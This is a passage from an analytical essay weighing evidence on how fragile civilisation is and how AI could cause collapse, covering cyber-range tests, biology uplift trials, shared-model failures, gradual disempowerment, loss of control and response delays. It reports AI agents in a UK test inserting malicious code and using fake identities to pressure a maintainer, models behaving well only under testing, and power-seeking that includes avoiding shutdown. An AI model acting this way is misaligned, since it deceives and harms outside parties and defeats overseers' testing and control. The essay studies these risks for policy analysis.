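In each of these cases, people recovered by using something the shock had left intact. Spain had the French grid, CrowdStrike's customers had working hardware, and the banks had governments that could still borrow. Even COVID-19, which was worldwide, spared the laboratories and factories that made the vaccines. A shock that disabled most regions and most systems at once would take away that help, so these four cases don't show whether people could recover from one.

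### Whether bigger shocks are different

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have concentrated too much on hazards, such as an asteroid or a war, and too little on the society that a hazard strikes. The harm a given hazard does depends on how vulnerable that society is. Harm can also grow beyond the direct impact, which the paper calls amplification, as when a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. The paper also describes latent risk, which lies dormant until circumstances change. For example, if governments cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, a disaster that interrupted the spraying would cause sudden warming.

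They picture the world as a ball resting in a valley. After a small push the ball rolls back, but a big enough push takes it over the ridge, and it then rolls down the other side with no further pushing. They think three trends have made the fall more likely or worse: closer connections between countries; less diversity in crops, suppliers and institutions; and heavier dependence on technology that no individual fully understands.

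On this account, connection helps against small shocks and hurts in large ones. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow the image of a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. The four recent recoveries are consistent with this account, but equally consistent with a world that would also recover from much larger shocks, because all four shocks were small enough that both views predict recovery. Arnscheidt and colleagues present a conceptual framework and don't measure *s\**, the smallest shock that would cause collapse. An advocate can use their work to explain why past recoveries are weak reassurance, but not as evidence that *s\** is low.

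### Old states and old populations

In 2023 a team led by the ecologist Marten Scheffer studied whether states become more likely to end as they get older. They applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age, to 324 premodern states. The method estimates the hazard, which is the chance that a state ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If age made no difference, the hazard would be constant. At a constant 0.5 per cent a year, for example, states would last 200 years on average, and 37 per cent would last longer than that.

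Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) reports that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off, unlike the human risk of dying, which doubles every six or seven years. The pattern was similar in Europe, China and the early Americas. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports much the same result from a second database of 291 polities. Scheffer and his co-authors suggest environmental damage and growing inequality among the possible causes.

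The fragility argument depends heavily on what counts as the end of a state. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes the study's data, which Kemp compiled. An "end" can be the breakdown of a whole society, but also a coup that replaces one dynasty with another, or Rome's change from republic to empire. Kemp writes that separating genuine collapses from changes of ruler would make the dataset far more useful. He left out thirty polities because their dates were too uncertain or their statehood was in doubt, including the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui, which feature in many popular accounts of collapse. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts the project, has since recorded a stricter version in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that their risk of ending did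 not change with age.

The findings may also not apply to modern societies. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) reports that the team stopped at 1800, partly because modern states behave fundamentally differently. Scheffer still thinks that perceived unfairness and scarcity can destabilise societies today. Even if he is right, a state can collapse without its civilisation collapsing. No Chinese dynasty in the past two thousand years lasted much beyond three centuries, but farming, cities and writing continued under the next one. The same figures could therefore support an argument that Chinese civilisation is resilient.

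Societies may recover more slowly from crises before they break down. *Resilience* describes how the Pueblo maize farmers of what is now the south-western United States went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and took longer to recover each time. Theorists call this "critical slowing down" and look for it as a sign that a system is close to a tipping point. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* points out that such breakdowns may often mean that people lost trust in the old way of life and took up another, so an archaeologist who finds an abandoned village can't assume that the villagers died.

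Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, followed people instead of states. They used radiocarbon dates from sixteen regions over 30,000 years, on the reasoning that more people leave more datable remains. A downturn is a period when the number of dates falls significantly below the expected growth. They found 154 and scored how deep each one went and how far the population recovered by the end. If *b* is the level at the start, *x* the lowest level and *e* the level at the end, the recovery score is

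2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b* − *x*| + |*b* − *e*|) − 1.

A population index that falls from 100 to 60 and climbs back to 90 scores 0.6. The median score was 0.64, so a typical population recovered most of what it had lost. Only about a third of the downturns more than halved the index. Still, 86 per cent of all downturns ended below the starting level, often because another downturn interrupted the recovery. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 29 lasted more than 500, so people alive at the start of one would rarely have seen it end.

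Riris and colleagues' main finding is that populations with more frequent downturns resisted later ones better and recovered further. Farmers and herders had more downturns than other groups. The researchers speculate that survivors passed on what they had learned. This fits Manheim's worry about societies that go a long time without failures.

Part of the correlation may come from the method, however. Riris and colleagues calculate frequency by dividing a downturn's place in its region's sequence by the downturn's length. A region's fifth downturn scores 100 per thousand years if it lasts 50 years, but 10 if it lasts 500. Short downturns therefore count as frequent, and they have less time to become deep. Riris and colleagues also left out published cases with no downturn, which might have included the most robust populations. The durations seem to matter more to the fragility argument than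 the frequency result does.

*Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp's own reading of history, calls societies "Goliaths" if a few people control them through violence and the threat of it. They arise where rulers can seize storable food such as grain, monopolise weapons and prevent people from leaving. As the elite takes more, the society weakens, until it collapses under the kind of drought or invasion that earlier generations survived. Many subjects were better off after a collapse, with fewer taxes and, in some places, better diets.

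Kemp expects a modern collapse to be far worse than past ones, for three reasons. People who left a failing empire could usually farm or forage, but most people in rich countries cannot feed themselves. Rulers once fought to keep power with swords, and some now have nuclear weapons. Hazards such as climate change have also grown. Only the point about food concerns fragility. The other two concern bigger shocks, so an advocate who has already counted them under premise 2 shouldn't count them again. Dependence on others for food is uneven, since about a quarter of the world's workers are still in agriculture, although many of them rely on bought seed, fuel and fertiliser.

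### Whether survivors would rebuild

Nobody has observed the collapse of an industrial civilisation, so people debating recovery rely on smaller cases and on what survivors would have left to use. In 2020, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez asked whether a collapse would lead directly to human extinction within a few decades. She considered catastrophes that kill 50, 90 and 99.99 per cent of people, the last leaving about 800,000 alive. She judged extinction very unlikely in the milder cases and still fairly unlikely in the worst, though with much less confidence.

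Her case rests partly on stored food. If stocks would last the whole population four months, a tenth of the population could live on them for more than three years, provided the stocks survive and people can reach them. That would give survivors time to learn to farm. The number of separate groups also matters. If each of a thousand groups has only a 1 per cent chance of lasting, and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one lasts is 1 − 0.99^1,000, or more than 99.99 per cent. But as with Manheim's components, the result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A climate disaster that ruined harvests everywhere could end all thousand groups.

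Rodriguez asked about extinction, but people might survive without ever regaining modern technology. The philosopher William MacAskill concluded in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that recovery was likely even after enormous losses. Hiroshima had some trams running three days after the bomb and later became a thriving city. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's population without ending its economic development. Survivors today would also inherit domesticated crops, tools and libraries, none of which the first farmers had. These examples are encouraging, but Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, and medieval Europeans mostly grew their own food.

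The best-known doubt about recovery, raised by Bostrom, concerns used-up fuel and minerals. Arnscheidt and colleagues, who cite Haydn Belfield's 2023 work on collapse and recovery, add that cheap energy drove the first industrial revolution, so survivors without it might stay at a preindustrial level. They are less worried about metals, which survivors could scavenge from ruined cities. Charcoal and water power could replace some of the coal, and Brazil still makes part of its iron with charcoal. But forests grow slowly, and a large industry would need many of them. MacAskill counts the problem as a reason to leave coal in the ground.

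Skills may be harder to store than metal. A library can preserve the design of a lathe, but a machinist also knows how the cut should sound, and that knowledge could be lost if a generation had to spend its time finding food. Arnscheidt and colleagues add that people need enough others to cooperate with, so the smallest self-sustaining population may be much larger than genetics alone would suggest. They think it is unclear whether humanity could recover from a global collapse, but they call complete extinction "a high bar".

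It's also unclear how much to infer from the first industrial revolution. People invented agriculture independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that others would do so again. Industrialisation began only once and then spread, so we can't tell from that one case whether it was likely to happen or depended on luck. But survivors would know that steam engines had worked, so they would not have to wait for someone to think of the idea.

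A rebuilt society might also have worse values, according to the EA Forum's topic page. MacAskill argues that slavery might not have been abolished without particular campaigners and circumstances. If so, a society could regain modern technology and still practise slavery. But the loss would be existential only if it lasted, and the examples of the Pueblo villagers and the Chinese dynasties suggest that social orders rarely last. An advocate who relies on this possibility needs to explain what would make the bad values persist.

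### The worst case that scientists have modelled

Researchers have studied nuclear winter in more detail than any other severe case. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and cause harvests to fail. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated how many people would starve by combining climate simulations with models of crops and fisheries. They considered wars that produced between 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot, the largest being a war between the United States and Russia. In that war, about 360 million people would die directly, and more than five billion would have no food by the end of the second year. In the smallest war, 27 million would die directly and about 255 million would have no food.

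This estimate supports premise 1 more than any other does, since most of the harm comes from the failure of the food system. But the headline figures depend on the assumptions that international trade stops, farmers keep growing the same crops in the same places, and people have used up stored food by the second year. They also depend on each country giving as many people as possible a bare minimum of calories and everyone else nothing. The assumption of perfect rationing lowers the estimate, while the others raise it.

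Later work on adaptation challenges the farming and trade assumptions. Researchers associated with ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people in disasters, argue that cold-tolerant crops, seaweed and food made from wood or natural gas could prevent most of the famine if countries acted quickly and kept trading. That much cooperation is hard to expect just after a nuclear war. An older dispute is over the soot, without which there would be no global famine of this kind. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot rose high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Advocates of the higher estimates replied that the simulated city contained too little to burn.

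If the highest estimate is right, more than a billion people would still be alive, about as many as lived in 1800. Many of them would be in places like Australia and New Zealand, where farming could continue. By the definitions used here, this would be a global catastrophe and very probably a collapse. Whether it would be an existential catastrophe depends on whether civilisation would recover, which is debated and which Xia and colleagues did not model.

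### What survival can prove

Humanity's survival of ice ages, plagues and volcanic eruptions does not show that it can survive almost anything, partly because of survivorship bias. Nobody is left to study a history that ended in extinction, so people who look back will always find that their ancestors survived, however dangerous the past was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called the resulting blind spot an "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

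Selection bias affects some kinds of evidence more than others. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated in 2019 what 200,000 years of human survival implies about natural extinction risk. If the risk were 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be (1 − 1/87,000)^200,000, or about 10 per cent, so they concluded that the true risk was probably lower. They also looked for signs of selection bias, for instance by comparing the result with the survival of other species, and did not find enough to overturn it. Local collapses are easier to study, because neighbours and descendants live to record them. But if a global collapse had been permanent, there would be no archaeologists to study it. The historical record therefore contains only partial or temporary collapses, and the rate of recovery in it will overstate the chance of recovering from a global one.

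The other problem affects premise 2 as much as premise 3. Long survival is evidence about hazards that existed for all that time, such as asteroids. Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would be 0.99^80, or 45 per cent, so our survival over that period can't rule out a risk that high. For a technology only a few years old, past survival rules out almost no level of risk. This lack of evidence for safety doesn't show that the risk is large.

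### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad, who wrote the essay series *Exaggerating the Risks*, thinks that people worried about existential risk often forget this. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Thorstad argues that estimates like this have too little evidence behind them. To show that climate change or a pandemic could end humanity, someone has to explain how it would kill the last survivors on remote islands or stop them from ever recovering. He finds that writers often describe a terrible disaster and then conclude that it could cause extinction without giving that explanation. He also distrusts surveys of people who work on existential risk, because those who think the danger is small rarely choose that career.

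He is right that steps are missing, such as the one from a famine that kills five billion to the end of humanity's potential. His objection is weaker against premise 1, because a government might act against a one per cent chance of mass starvation even if extinction were impossible.

In a separate paper, Thorstad argues that great danger can make preventing it less valuable in the long run. Suppose each century of human life is worth *v* and has the same chance *r* of ending in extinction, in which case that century and all later ones are worth nothing. The expected value of the future is then

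*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With a risk of one in six, that comes to five centuries' worth. Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*. The gain is *fv*, whatever *r* is, so even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one ordinary century. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut removes more danger but saves a shorter expected future, and the two effects cancel out.

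The result undercuts Bostrom's calculation of 10¹⁶ future lives for anyone who believes that civilisation will always be this fragile. The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", and that if it survives, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. The future would then be long enough to restore most of Bostrom's numbers. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect such a fall. An advocate who uses those numbers therefore has to argue both that civilisation is fragile now and that it will stop being so, which is harder than arguing for either alone.

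### How fragile the evidence allows

The cases give rough bounds on *s\** for particular kinds of shock. It is higher than a pandemic that kills 0.2 per cent of the world's people or a financial panic that cuts world output by 1 per cent. The Black Death suggests that a society can lose a third of its members and keep its main institutions, at least where most people grow food. If Xia and colleagues are roughly right, *s\** is lower than a war that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the sky. Most of the feared disasters lie between these bounds, where there is very little evidence.

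An advocate can defend the claim that modern systems turn small faults into wide disruption, and that a shock that stopped food or power in most regions for longer than stocks last could kill many times more people than it struck directly. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that civilisation is one bad year from collapse. Premise 3 is weaker still, because although permanent loss is possible, nobody can calculate its probability from past frequency, and most of the partial collapses on record ended in recovery or in a different kind of society. Anyone who estimates that probability is making a judgement about fuel, skills and cooperation among survivors, and should say which of these they expect to fail.

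## Trace how AI could cause the damage

Collapse happens when a shock is at least as large as *s\**, so AI could cause it either by delivering a shock bigger than society can now withstand or by weakening society until an ordinary shock is enough. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a similar distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently cripples it. An accumulative risk is a build-up of smaller disruptions that wears down resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

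The advocate can test how much a particular story depends on premise 1 by imagining the same AI in a sturdier world, with a year's food in store, power grids that fail separately and a second supplier for everything important. If the disaster would still happen, the advocate can leave fragility out of the argument. If the harm would be limited to a bad month, the argument depends almost entirely on fragility.

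### Attacks on infrastructure

For a cyberattack to cause collapse, the attacker must break into defended networks, reach the machines that control power or water, disable them in many regions at once, and keep them disabled for longer than supplies last. There is good evidence about the hacking but much less about the other steps.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on hacking puzzles. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must chain many steps together. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on an imitation company network. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in two of ten attempts.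 A second range imitates industrial controls, which matter more for power and water, and Digital Watch reported that no model had completed it. Tech Jacks Solutions, a weaker source that could not open AISI's original post, says that Mythos completed it by May in about three of ten attempts.

Real networks are harder to attack than the ranges, which have no active defenders or defensive software. AISI adds that a model isn't penalised for setting off alerts, and Bowley (2026) points out in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that the model also started inside the network. The results therefore show that a model can carry out a long attack when nobody resists, but not how often it would succeed against a utility with a competent security team, which a small water company may not have.

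Breaking into a power grid also may not cause lasting damage. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand. To cause a longer outage, an attacker would have to destroy equipment or keep the engineers out. An outage across a wider area would also mean succeeding in many places at once, which is much more likely if the grids share a flaw.

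AI could make a wide attack easier by letting a small group work on many targets at once, which previously took a large team. The number of possible attackers depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In 2025 these models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in AISI's cyber tests, and by July 2026 the gap had narrowed. AISI cautions that this trend does not show whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in capability. Defenders can use the same AI skills. For example, AISI staff used models to find and fix several real weaknesses in their research platform in two weeks.

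Fragility matters more for cyberattacks than for any other kind of deliberate attack, because malicious code kills few people directly and nearly all of the harm would come from systems that stop working afterwards. In a sturdier world, the same attack would be expensive but probably brief.

### Help with biological weapons

AI could also help someone make a pathogen, which would be an example of Bostrom's "easy nukes". METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But a novice would still have to turn good answers into successful laboratory work.

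*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. In the study, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five without them (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

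The trial does not show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the results, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

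Even a modest increase in novices' success could matter. Suppose that without AI there is a 5 per cent chance of at least one serious attack in a decade, and that the expected number of attacks rises in proportion to novices' success. Multiplying that success by 1.4 would raise the chance to about 7 per cent, and multiplying it by 2.62 would raise it to about 13 per cent. The true effect on attacks could well be smaller, because participants in the trial were given a laboratory and materials and did not have to combine the tasks into a complete project. It could also be larger, because models have improved since the trial.

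Newer evidence is mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the field and concludes that AI helps mainly with digital tasks. It cites a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet, and an analysis arguing that hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people assume. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a trial in which 20 people planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's new model or a rival. Reflection concluded that neither gave novices material help. But the result was not statistically significant, and comparing two models shows little about how much more either helps than a search engine.

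Novices may also be the wrong people to test. Chan and colleagues expect lone attackers to remain limited by their practical skills, but an organised group can pool its members' expertise and equipment and so make better use of a model's output. Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, was such a group. States gain less in relative terms because they already have experts.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked biologists, biosecurity specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely humans were to cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median forecast was 0.3 per cent before they saw the trial's results and 0.2 per cent afterwards. It was 0.7 per cent on the condition that a future trial found that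 models raised novices' success from 5 to 25 per cent. The forecast risk rises less than skill, perhaps because it includes laboratory accidents and because an attacker also needs materials and a motive.

An outbreak of that size would be far from a collapse, since COVID-19 killed about 150 times as many people in two years without causing one. The argument depends on a pathogen that is much deadlier and still spreads well. Chan and colleagues report that no published study has yet used AI to design a new human pathogen and shown in the laboratory that it works. A state or group might instead enhance an existing pathogen.

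How much fragility matters depends on how deadly the disease is. If it infected nearly everyone and killed nearly everyone it infected, stockpiles and backup suppliers would save few people. If it killed 3 per cent of adults, most of the eventual deaths might come from unstaffed power stations and undelivered food, and a more resilient society could prevent many of those deaths.

### Many institutions, few models

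Institutions could also fail together without an attacker. If hospitals, banks and utilities rely on the same few models, a fault in one model is a common-cause failure, as the faulty CrowdStrike update was. Kasirzadeh describes two ways such a fault can grow. One system's mistaken output can become another's input, so errors accumulate, or a disturbance can grow with each pass through a feedback loop.

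Staff would notice a complete outage and could return to older methods if they still knew them. A shared misjudgement is harder to notice. If every bank's model underestimated the risk of the same kind of loan, each bank would look normal beside its competitors until they all lost money together. Banks misjudged American mortgages in much the same way before 2008.

Good measurements of this dependence are scarce. At the end of 2025 Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received nearly nine-tenths of what businesses spent on access to language models. The estimate shows a concentrated market, but it does not distinguish firms that use a model to draft emails from firms that could not operate without one. Using several suppliers may also give less protection than it seems to. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more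 than 350 language models and found that, on one standard test, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that institutions will hand over critical work quickly. They argue that organisations take decades to reorganise around a new technology and are slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Those figures are now old, but an advocate can still check the general point by asking how many essential services would stop if a particular model did. There is currently little evidence that any single model's failure could stop a country's food or power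 supply.

This argument depends on fragility because the initial fault is small. If every hospital and bank had a tested fallback, the fault would only be a nuisance.

### Erosion before the shock

Kasirzadeh's main illustration of accumulative risk is set in 2040, after AI has been weakening society for years. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake images and documents have ruined public trust, and governments watch everyone. AI-driven hackers then attack power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that can no longer cooperate drift into war. AI has lowered *s\** before the shock arrives, so it adds to the fragility that makes the shock so damaging.

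The illustration does not quite support the hypothesis that a modest disturbance could be enough once resilience is gone, because simultaneous attacks on the grids of three continents would be a grave emergency even today. Narayanan and Kapoor also observe that her account still relies heavily on cyberattackers and similar threats. They worry more about inequality and the decline of democracy, which they expect to be very serious but probably not existential.

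Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past societies collapsed without permanent loss. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a disaster can spread, but the world recovered from it, so it does not help to show that the damage would be permanent.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like Kasirzadeh's include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who are losing their jobs and liberties usually organise against whoever is responsible. Regulators respond too. Automated trading probably contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices, and new rules then allowed exchanges to halt trading. The objection is slightly too strong, since Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and expects society to gradually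 lose its ability to correct itself. But she does not show why the damage would outpace the correction. Opposition doesn't entirely reassure Jedlička either, because he thinks conflict over AI could become a major disruption before the technology itself does.

### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of control that need not involve any breakdown. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to obey. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, firms and states that kept people in charge would lose to those that did not. Institutions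 would then have less reason to give people what they want, and people would have less power to demand it.

Governments might try to prevent this by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. They compare such a state to countries that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Companies enriched by AI could also use their money to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

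In the milder version, people remain comfortable but no longer decide anything important. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider even the milder version an enormous loss of human potential, and an existential catastrophe if permanent.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the economic part, since it estimates that a technology that reduced labour's share of income would raise wages in twelve industrialised economies. This is compatible with the milder version, in which people may well grow richer. The paper's other example, Norway, is a stronger objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy that shares them widely. However, it was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians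 to run it. The example suggests that strong institutions can survive one source of independent wealth, but it can't show what would happen if governments no longer needed people at all.

Large food reserves and reliable power grids would not prevent gradual disempowerment, and might even speed up the adoption of AI. The fragile thing in this scenario is the tie between institutions and the people they serve. An advocate can reasonably call that fragility a weakness of civilisation, but evidence from blackouts and supply chains is irrelevant to it.

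### An AI that could overpower anyone

The decisive risk that Bostrom had in mind is a sudden loss of control. Kasirzadeh traces this risk to two claims. The first is that a system can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, including a foolish or harmful one. The second is that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. In the standard thought experiment, a superintelligence told to make paperclips eliminates humanity because people might stop it and their bodies contain useful material.

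If an AI could overpower even a robust civilisation, as in Bostrom's scenario, fragility would add very little to the case for regulating it. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of such an AI and a separate 10 per cent chance of a lesser AI disaster, which would bring down a fragile society half the time and a sturdy one a tenth of the time. The total risk of collapse or worse is 2 + 5 = 7 per cent for the fragile society and 2 + 1 = 3 per cent for the sturdy one. The difference of 4 percentage points comes entirely from the lesser disaster, because the more powerful AI adds the same 2 points to both totals.

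In an intermediate case, an AI too weak to defeat a well-prepared world might still succeed in one where it could seize a few data centres and threaten the power supply. Fragility would matter then, but an advocate who relies on this case has to say roughly how capable the AI is.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against the intentions of its developer or user, a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle it. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until further observations ruled out an impact. They think the paperclip story ignores how organisations adopt technology, because a robot that stole paperclips when someone asked for them quickly would fail tests in less important jobs before it could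 ever run a factory.

Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that during an AISI test in the summer of 2026, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. They also created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The test conditions were unusual because AISI allows internet access and disables some safety filters to find out what models can do, according to Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test*. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary products behave this way, and it does not show that any model had a lasting aim of gaining power.

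The agents failed a test and AISI's security staff noticed, which partly confirms what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. But the agents were already deceiving someone outside the test, which weakens the assumption that early failures will stay where they can do no harm. The risk of catastrophe is still speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, but there is somewhat less reason to think it is zero.

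Further testing may also reduce uncertainty less than it did for the asteroid, because a model might behave well only when it detects a test. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can inspect a model's internal workings and put other safeguards around it. These are real advantages, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the value of inspection depends on the system's design and on how much developers invest in understanding it.

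## Test whether a response after the fact would come too late

Like Bostrom, Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) warns that some failures may be "too consequential to provide a second chance". But governments usually react to the first harm they notice rather than the final damage, so they are too late only if that harm becomes irreversible before they can act.

### Four delays and a deadline

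To react to a harm, a government has to notice it, identify its cause, decide what to do and implement the decision. Let *L* be the time from the first visible harm to the end of these steps, and let *T* be the time from the first visible harm to irreversible harm. A reaction can prevent the irreversible harm only if *L* is less than *T*.

Suppose officials need 7 days to notice a harm, 14 to find the cause, 60 to agree on an emergency rule and 30 to carry it out, so the total delay, *L*, is 111 days. They would have more than two months to spare if the harm became irreversible after 180 days, but would be three weeks late if it became irreversible after 90. A law passed in advance might cut the decision from 60 days to 2, which would reduce *L* to 53 days and let officials act within the 90-day limit. This is the best argument for the shutdown power that the student in The Progressive wanted.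 The law would not shorten the delay enough if the harm became irreversible after 40 days.

In Bostrom's superintelligence scenario, the first visible harm may also be the last, so *T* is close to zero and no reaction is fast enough. In gradual disempowerment, *T* could be decades. But *L* could be just as long, because no single event makes clear what is happening, and the institutions that would have to respond are themselves changing.

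Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, listed actions a government might have to take in an AI crisis, such as containing a model already in use, and asked whether it could take each one in the time a given scenario allows. They judged that a government that had not prepared could not take most of the actions they rated in time. The shortfall was larger for loss of control and seizures of power than for biological and cyber attacks, where existing agencies could do part of the work.

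In this pilot study, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and relied on its own judgement, so the results are illustrative. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, and the response would fail if any one of them were missing. If a government had a 90 per cent chance of having each one ready, and the chances were independent, it would have all 12 ready with probability 0.9^12, or 28 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because a government that prepares well in one area probably prepares well in others, but a response can still fail even when most of it is ready.

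Mengesha and colleagues also discuss "if-then commitments", which specify in advance which findings will trigger which measures. These make the decision faster without requiring anyone to predict when the trigger will occur. But someone must be able to tell that it has occurred, and developers currently publish different thresholds that outsiders cannot reliably check.

### When the harm doubles

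Some harms grow while officials deliberate. If the damage doubles every *D* days, a delay of *d* days multiplies it by

2^(*d*/*D*).

If the damage doubles every 3 days, a 14-day delay multiplies it by 2^(14/3), or about 25. If it doubles every week, the same delay multiplies it by 4, and if it doubles every month, by about 1.4. Two people can therefore agree that a threat is serious and still disagree about whether a 14-day delay matters, because they assume different growth rates.

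COVID-19 allows a check on the formula. Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, fitted a disease transmission model to reported cases and deaths in more than 3,000 counties. They then reran it with the same social distancing measures starting a week or two earlier. In the version they released in May 2020, starting one week earlier would have prevented 54 per cent of US deaths up to 3 May, and two weeks earlier would have prevented 89 per cent. In the New York area, the figures were 86 and 98 per cent.

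For a doubling time of 3 days, the formula predicts reductions of 80 per cent for one week and 96 per cent for two. The New York figures are slightly higher. The national figures are lower and correspond to deaths doubling every four to six days, probably because the virus was spreading more slowly in many other places. An English study, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, put the reduction in cases at 74 per cent for one week and 93 per cent for two, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 3.6 days. In Germany, moving social distancing by five days changed the number of cases at least threefold, according to the review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*.

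This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all these studies are simulations using models in which an early epidemic grows exponentially. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* compared regions that acted at different times and found that earlier orders changed the time to the peak by only about a day on average, although the effect was fairly strong for regions that acted late. The Johns Hopkins Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium's *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of the May version, objected that Pei and colleagues had lumped very different measures together and that their results applied mainly to dense cities. Pei and colleagues acknowledged that real governments face uncertainty and economic worries, and that people may be slower to comply before they feel at risk. The exact number of lives lost to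 delay is therefore doubtful, but it was very probably large where the virus was spreading fastest.

The same work shows why noticing takes so long. The model assumes an average of nine days between a person becoming contagious and a test confirming the case, and on 15 March 2020 tests were finding only about 18 per cent of infections. If infections double every three days, they grow eightfold in nine days, so the true total would be more than forty times the official count.

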